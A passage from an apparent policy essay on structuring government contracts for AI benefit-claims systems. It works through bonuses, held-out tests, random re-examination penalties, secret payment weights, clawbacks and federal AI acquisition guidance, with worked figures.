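The vendor should earn the $4 bonus only in quarters when it meets every minimum standard. The agency might require 95 percent accuracy, a decision on 99 percent of claims within 30 days, a stated reason in every refusal letter, and no more than 1 percent of claims handed back. A vendor that misses one standard loses the whole bonus, which is worth $320,000 to an honest vendor.

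A vendor then can't make up for wrong decisions by being fast. Defense award-fee plans often allowed that kind of trade. GAO found in 2005 that some paid part of the fee for work rated marginal, one step below satisfactory. The current federal ban on paying for unsatisfactory work applies to overall performance, so a strong result in one area can still offset a weak one in another.

All-or-nothing standards expose the vendor to bad luck. If its true performance just meets each of four standards, and each measurement has a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing it, it will lose the bonus in about 19 percent of quarters. A vendor can protect itself by performing better than the standards require, but it will charge for doing so.

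The bigger objection is that losing $320,000 over a narrow miss gives the vendor a strong reason to alter the number, so someone else has to do the measuring. A vendor that misses a standard early in the quarter also has no bonus left to work for. Monthly bonuses would reduce that problem, though each month would offer fewer cases to measure.

### Taking the count away from the vendor

The agency can record each claim's arrival in its own system, which the vendor can't edit, and record the decision when the letter goes out. This costs little and would have prevented the late entries at Balfour Beatty. Measuring accuracy costs more, an assumed $50 per sampled claim, because an experienced examiner has to decide each one again.

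Government examiners can be biased in the system's favor. The office that bought the system may want it to look good, and people who see a computer's answer tend to agree with it. The examiners should therefore work for a different office and decide each claim without seeing the system's answer.

The agency should also have pairs of examiners decide the same claims before it writes any accuracy target. If the examiners agree on only 90 percent of claims, a 95 percent standard means very little, because the vendor could dispute half the errors and often have a good case.

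### A new held-out test every quarter

A held-out test uses cases the vendor has never seen. The number of cases depends on how small a shortfall the agency wants to detect. To tell a system that is 95 percent accurate from one that is 92 percent accurate, it needs

n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.92 × 0.08)) ÷ 0.03]² ≈ 380

The 1.645 limits the chance of failing a system that is right 95 percent of the time to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of catching a system that is right only 92 percent of the time. The vendor fails if its system gets 27 or more of the 380 cases wrong.

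The test needs about 150 cases to distinguish 95 percent from 90 percent, and about 3,100 to distinguish 95 from 94. The total number of claims hardly affects how many cases are needed, so a large contract can afford the test more easily than a small one. Here the test costs $19,000 a quarter, a little over 1 percent of what the agency pays the vendor. An agency especially worried about wrongful refusals needs to sample those separately.

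The test needs new cases each quarter because it usually runs on the vendor's computers, so the vendor may have a copy of the cases after one use. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), tells federal agencies buying AI to consider building a test environment on their own networks, which would keep the vendor from getting the cases. Otherwise, the agency can mix test claims into the ordinary queue, which also makes it harder for the system to recognize a test.

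The test also has to reproduce the conditions that lead the system to guess. If the agency submits 380 complete files, the version that guesses on day five will score 97 percent, because it never has to guess. Some test claims must therefore be missing a letter until day eight.

Repeated attempts weaken the test, as they did on Chatbot Arena. A 92 percent system passes one time in five. If the vendor enters five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 67 percent. Retesting one passing version on fresh cases cuts the chance of accepting a bad version to about 13 percent. The contract should limit the number of entries and keep any new version out of service until it passes.

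### Random checks and the size of the penalty

A test shows what a version can do, while re-examining closed claims shows what it did. The agency picks a random sample after the vendor has closed the claims, has its examiners decide them again, and deducts money for each error. If a wrong closure gains the vendor $20 and the agency checks 2 percent of claims, then

penalty ≥ $20 ÷ 0.02 = $1,000 for each error found

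That figure assumes every guess is wrong. In this example half the guesses are right, and honest decisions are wrong 3 percent of the time, so guessing raises the chance of an error by only 47 percentage points. Under the original contract, the penalty would have to be

$20 ÷ (0.02 × 0.47) ≈ $2,130

Once the agency cuts the bonus to $4, a penalty of about $430 is enough to deter guessing. A $1,000 penalty leaves a comfortable margin, but only because the smaller bonus makes guessing less profitable.

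The agency can check fewer claims and charge more for each error it finds. In every row of this table, the vendor pays an average of $20 per wrong decision.

| Share checked | Penalty per error found | Cost of checking, per quarter | Typical swing in an honest vendor's penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 | $50,000 | $11,000 |
| 2% | $1,000 | $100,000 | $8,000 |
| 10% | $200 | $500,000 | $3,000 |

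An honest vendor makes 3,000 errors a quarter and expects to pay about $60,000 in every row of the table. It will add that to its price, so the agency mostly gets its own money back. The agency gains the difference between the honest vendor's payment and the $248,000 that a guessing vendor would pay.

The vendor's lawyers will object that $1,000 is far more than the $16.80 the agency paid for the claim, and American courts often refuse to enforce penalties out of proportion to the harm. The agency can answer this by writing the term as a refund of $20 for each estimated error. In a 2 percent sample, each error found represents about 50 in the whole quarter, so the refund comes to $1,000.

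A harder problem is that the $20 an error costs the vendor may be much less than the harm it does. Suppose an extra check costs 30 cents a claim and prevents one error in every 100 claims. The vendor would spend $30 to avoid a $20 charge, so it skips the check. A family that loses its benefits because of the error may lose hundreds of dollars. If the agency charged the vendor $500 for each error on average, an honest vendor would owe $1.5m a quarter, nearly the whole value of the contract. Few vendors would sign that contract without a much higher price. Where mistakes do this much damage, the agency needs people to make the decisions and a quick appeals process, as well as penalties.

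An agency that can do only one of the two checks should usually choose the re-examination. It covers real claims, and re-examining 2,000 of them measures accuracy more precisely than running 380 test cases. Its weakness is that examiners find mistakes only after claimants have received the wrong letters.

### Keeping the weights secret

Suppose the agency also wants to reward clearer letters and more accurate refusals. Only the vendor knows which is easier to improve. If the agency publishes the weights, the vendor will put all its effort into the easier one.

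*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a contract designed to reduce gaming. It contains two payment formulas, each giving a high weight to a different task. The buyer chooses between them at random and doesn't reveal the choice until the work is done. A contractor that dislikes risk will then work on both tasks to protect itself against an unlucky draw.

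In this example, the vendor's engineers can raise the score for letters by 10 points, raise the score for refusals by 9, or split their time and gain half of each. The published weights pay $10,000 a point for both scores. The secret weights pay $18,000 a point for one score and $2,000 for the other.

| Vendor's effort | Published weights | Secret weights, if letters pay more | Secret weights, if refusals pay more |
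|---|---|---|---|
| All on letters | $100,000 | $180,000 | $20,000 |
| All on refusals | $90,000 | $18,000 | $162,000 |
| Split equally | $95,000 | $99,000 | $91,000 |

If the weights are published, the vendor works only on the letters. Keeping them secret gives it a reason to split its effort, which costs it $5,000 on average but removes a $160,000 gamble.

A vendor that doesn't mind risk will gamble on one task. Ederer and colleagues proved that some published contract does better than the secret one if the contractor has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if it isn't cautious enough to work on both, or if the buyer doesn't much need both. Secrecy works best when the contractor is cautious and finds the two tasks almost equally easy, and when the measures contain little noise or their errors move together. Secrecy always makes the contractor's income less certain, and the buyer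 has to pay the contractor for bearing that risk.

There is little practical evidence on secret weights. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that examiners should hide which part of the syllabus they would test, and researchers have proposed similar secrecy for scoring English hospitals. Ederer and colleagues also cite a study in which published report cards led American hospitals and doctors to avoid sick patients. That study shows the harm a public score can do, but it doesn't test secret weights.

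A large technology company may hardly notice a $160,000 gamble, so the method suits small vendors better. The agency should publish both formulas and the odds, seal the result of the draw before the quarter starts, and draw again each quarter. Otherwise officials could pick the formula they prefer after seeing the results, or the vendor could work out the weights from past payments. Secret weights are the easiest repair for an agency to leave out, because random re-examination already provides some of the benefit of secrecy by keeping the vendor from knowing which claims the examiners will open.

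### A part of the fee that officials judge

Some of a vendor's good work doesn't show up in any count, such as warning the agency about a fault before anyone else has noticed it or rewriting a form that confuses claimants. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy showed in 1994 that an employer can use judgment to correct the distortions of a formula. But a court can't enforce a promise to reward work that only the employer can assess, so the worker has to trust the employer to pay.

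Ederer and colleagues note that letting officials use discretion after the fact works much like keeping the weights secret. A vendor that doesn't know what officials will value most has a reason not to neglect anything.

In government contracts, the problem has usually been generous scoring by officials rather than broken promises, so a judged component in the claims contract would probably pay nearly the full amount. It should therefore be small, perhaps $50,000 a quarter, and start from zero, with the buyer giving a written reason for every dollar it awards. It would be a good way to reward the vendor for reporting its own faults, because penalties elsewhere in the contract give the vendor a reason to keep quiet about them.

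Even a small judged fee takes staff time. If the board can't meet regularly and read the evidence, the agency would do better to spend the $50,000 on re-examining another 1,000 claims.

### Holding money back

Some errors come to light months later, when a claimant wins an appeal or tax records contradict an approval. The contract should let the agency recover what it paid for those decisions. GAO's audit described an intercontinental missile program with such a term but gave no example of it recovering any money. In an AI contract, a wrong decision should be enough to require repayment, since there may be no person whose intent the agency could prove.

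A refund by itself is a weak deterrent, as it is in WISeR. Suppose 30 percent of wrong decisions eventually come to light. Guessing on a slow claim then costs the vendor an average of

0.47 × 0.30 × $16.80 ≈ $2.37

in refunds, less than the $4 bonus it gains. The clawback adds to the penalties from random checks but can't replace them. It will also recover far more on wrongful refusals than on wrongful approvals, because people seldom appeal a decision in their favor. The agency has to look for wrongful approvals itself.

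Money is harder to recover than to withhold, especially from a start-up that may have closed. The agency could hold back 10 percent of each quarter's payments for a year, about $160,000. If the vendor borrows at 15 percent, the holdback costs the vendor $24,000, which it will add to its price. Small vendors pay the most to borrow, so a large holdback could drive away the competitors the agency needs.

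### Fixing the reset rule in advance

The cost of running an AI model of a given ability has been falling quickly. If the vendor's cost drops from $12 to $8 a claim, its profit doubles to $800,000 a quarter without any gaming, and officials will want a lower price. Resetting the price to match the vendor's costs would create the ratchet effect.

The contract can instead tie part of the price to an outside index, as it could with steel. Suppose $5 of the $12 pays for running the model. The contract could adjust that $5 each year in line with the published prices of several comparable models. If those prices fall 40 percent, the agency pays $2 less per claim and saves $200,000 a quarter. A vendor that finds further savings keeps them until the contract ends.

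Published prices are an imperfect guide to the vendor's costs, because the vendor may pay less than the list price or switch to a newer, more expensive model that makes fewer mistakes. The contract should name the comparison models, specify how to replace one that is no longer available, and limit how much the price can change in a year.

The accuracy standard needs the same treatment. If officials raise it whenever the vendor does well, a vendor with a system that is 98 percent accurate has a reason to keep the 95 percent version in service. The contract could instead state from the start that the standard will rise to 96 percent in the second year. The agency will sometimes set the increase too low, but it can correct that in the next competition, and a shorter contract limits the harm by bringing that competition sooner.

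### What the repaired contract pays

The table compares the vendor's quarterly profit under the original and new contracts. The new contract pays $12.80 a claim and the $4 bonus, applies the minimum standards and the held-out test, and deducts $1,000 for each error found in a 2 percent sample. The figures leave out the holdback, the judged component and any increase in price.

| What the vendor does | Accuracy | Original contract | Repaired contract |
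|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for all the papers | 97% | $400,000 | $340,000 |
| Hands the slow claims back | 97% | $640,000 | $16,000 |
| Guesses on about 4,300 slow claims | 95% | $485,000 | About $300,000 |
| Guesses on about 10,600 slow claims | 92% | $613,000 | About −$7,000 |
| Guesses on all 20,000 slow claims | 87.6% | $800,000 | −$168,000 |

Honest work, the least profitable choice under the original contract, is now the most profitable. The standards and the test do the most to punish large-scale guessing, because a vendor that fails them loses the whole bonus. The random checks are more effective against a vendor that guesses just enough to stay at 95 percent and would usually pass the test.

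If the vendor raises its price to cover the expected penalties and the cost of the holdback, the agency spends about $1.74m a quarter, including $119,000 for the test and the re-examinations. That is 9 percent more than it would have paid an honest vendor under the original contract, and 13 percent less than it would have paid a vendor that guessed.

These results assume that half the guesses are right. If 90 percent were right, guessing on every slow claim would leave overall accuracy at 95.6 percent, and the vendor would usually pass the test. It would gain $80,000 in bonuses and lose only $28,000 in extra penalties, so it would guess. The agency could raise the penalty to about $2,900. It would be simpler to set up its own software to block any decision on a file with a missing letter, and a rule like that can do more than a payment formula when the agency already knows which shortcut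 to forbid.

### What federal guidance asks for

OMB memorandum M-25-22 covers most federal AI contracts resulting from solicitations issued since the fall of 2025, except those for national security systems. The White House's list of OMB memoranda shows no replacement through June 2026. The table compares the memorandum's terms with the repairs.

| Repair | What M-25-22 says |
|---|---|
| Smaller bonus on one measure | Agencies must consider whether the measures match the outcomes they want and can capture baseline performance |
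| Independent measurement | Contracts must let the agency monitor the system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year |
| Held-out test | Agencies must use data they have defined, which the vendor should not be able to access and which should resemble live data |
| Test before a new version | Encouraged, along with a return to the old version if the new one fails |
| Penalties for sampled errors, clawbacks, secret weights, reset rules | No specific terms |

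The memorandum is strong on testing and gives much less guidance on money. Agencies may let the vendor run the tests, but they must then watch closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. An agency in a hurry could easily end up relying on the vendor's count again.

The claims system would probably count as "high-impact" AI, since its output largely decides whether people can use a government program. A companion memorandum sets minimum practices for such systems. According to the National Law Review, these include human oversight, an appeal or remedy for people affected, and a pause in any use that doesn't comply. These protections probably matter more for wrongful refusals than anything in the fee formula.

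The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many shared federal contracts, added a newer set of terms in the fall of 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause for language models that lets the government run automated assessments and suspend use at any time. The vendor also has seven days to report any material change that makes the outputs less truthful or degrades performance. An earlier draft explicitly let the government use its own benchmarks (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*).

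The right to suspend a system is only useful if the agency can work without the system. An office that receives 100,000 claims a quarter and has laid off its examiners can't credibly threaten to switch the software off, and its officials will be tempted to score the vendor generously. M-25-22 requires terms that make it easier to change vendors, such as the ability to move data and models. Those terms also help prevent gaming, though the memorandum presents them as a way to keep costs down.

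### When a plain price is better

The $4 bonus may not be worth paying. The vendor already decides the 80,000 quick claims within five days, so the agency is paying $320,000 a quarter for speed it would get anyway. With a flat $16 for every claim, an honest vendor would still earn $1.6m, and guessing on the slow claims would earn no extra fee. The agency would keep the standards and random checks, because the vendor could still save money by doing less careful work.

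The bonus can make sense if it changes what the vendor does. Suppose the vendor could get 10,000 of the slow claims decided within five days by phoning doctors, at $3 per claim. With the $4 bonus, the vendor would make the calls, and the agency would pay $40,000 more for 10,000 faster decisions. The agency can test whether the bonus has this effect by offering it on a random half of claims for two quarters and comparing the speed and accuracy of the two halves.

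Federal rules lean toward the simpler contract. The text that Rhodes and colleagues issued requires officials to use a firm fixed price when the risk is minimal or reasonably predictable. The executive order behind it, the White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), is less clear. It favors fixed prices "with performance-based considerations", but calls for tying profit to performance measures only "when appropriate". An official can therefore choose a fixed price without performance incentives and still comply with the order.

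A simple contract also protects the agency from its own mistakes. Dütting and colleagues explain that the theoretically best contract is often hard to interpret and can change a lot when the assumptions change slightly. In their worked example, the best contract earns the buyer 3.5, and the best contract that pays a simple share of the value earns it 3. A buyer unsure of its figures might sensibly give up the extra 0.5. A real agency would have to estimate every number in the claims contract, from the cost of a claim to the accuracy of a guess.

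For some work the agency should avoid performance pay. It has little to gain from a bonus if its examiners can't agree on the right answers, if errors take years to appear, or if it can't afford independent checks. The same is true if the harm from a wrong decision would far exceed any penalty a vendor would accept. In these cases the agency could pay a flat subscription for the system and leave the decisions to its own staff. The vendor would earn the same whether the staff approved a claim, refused it or waited for the doctor's letter. But it would also have less reason to improve the system during the contract, so the agency would have to rely on the prospect of renewal to motivate it.
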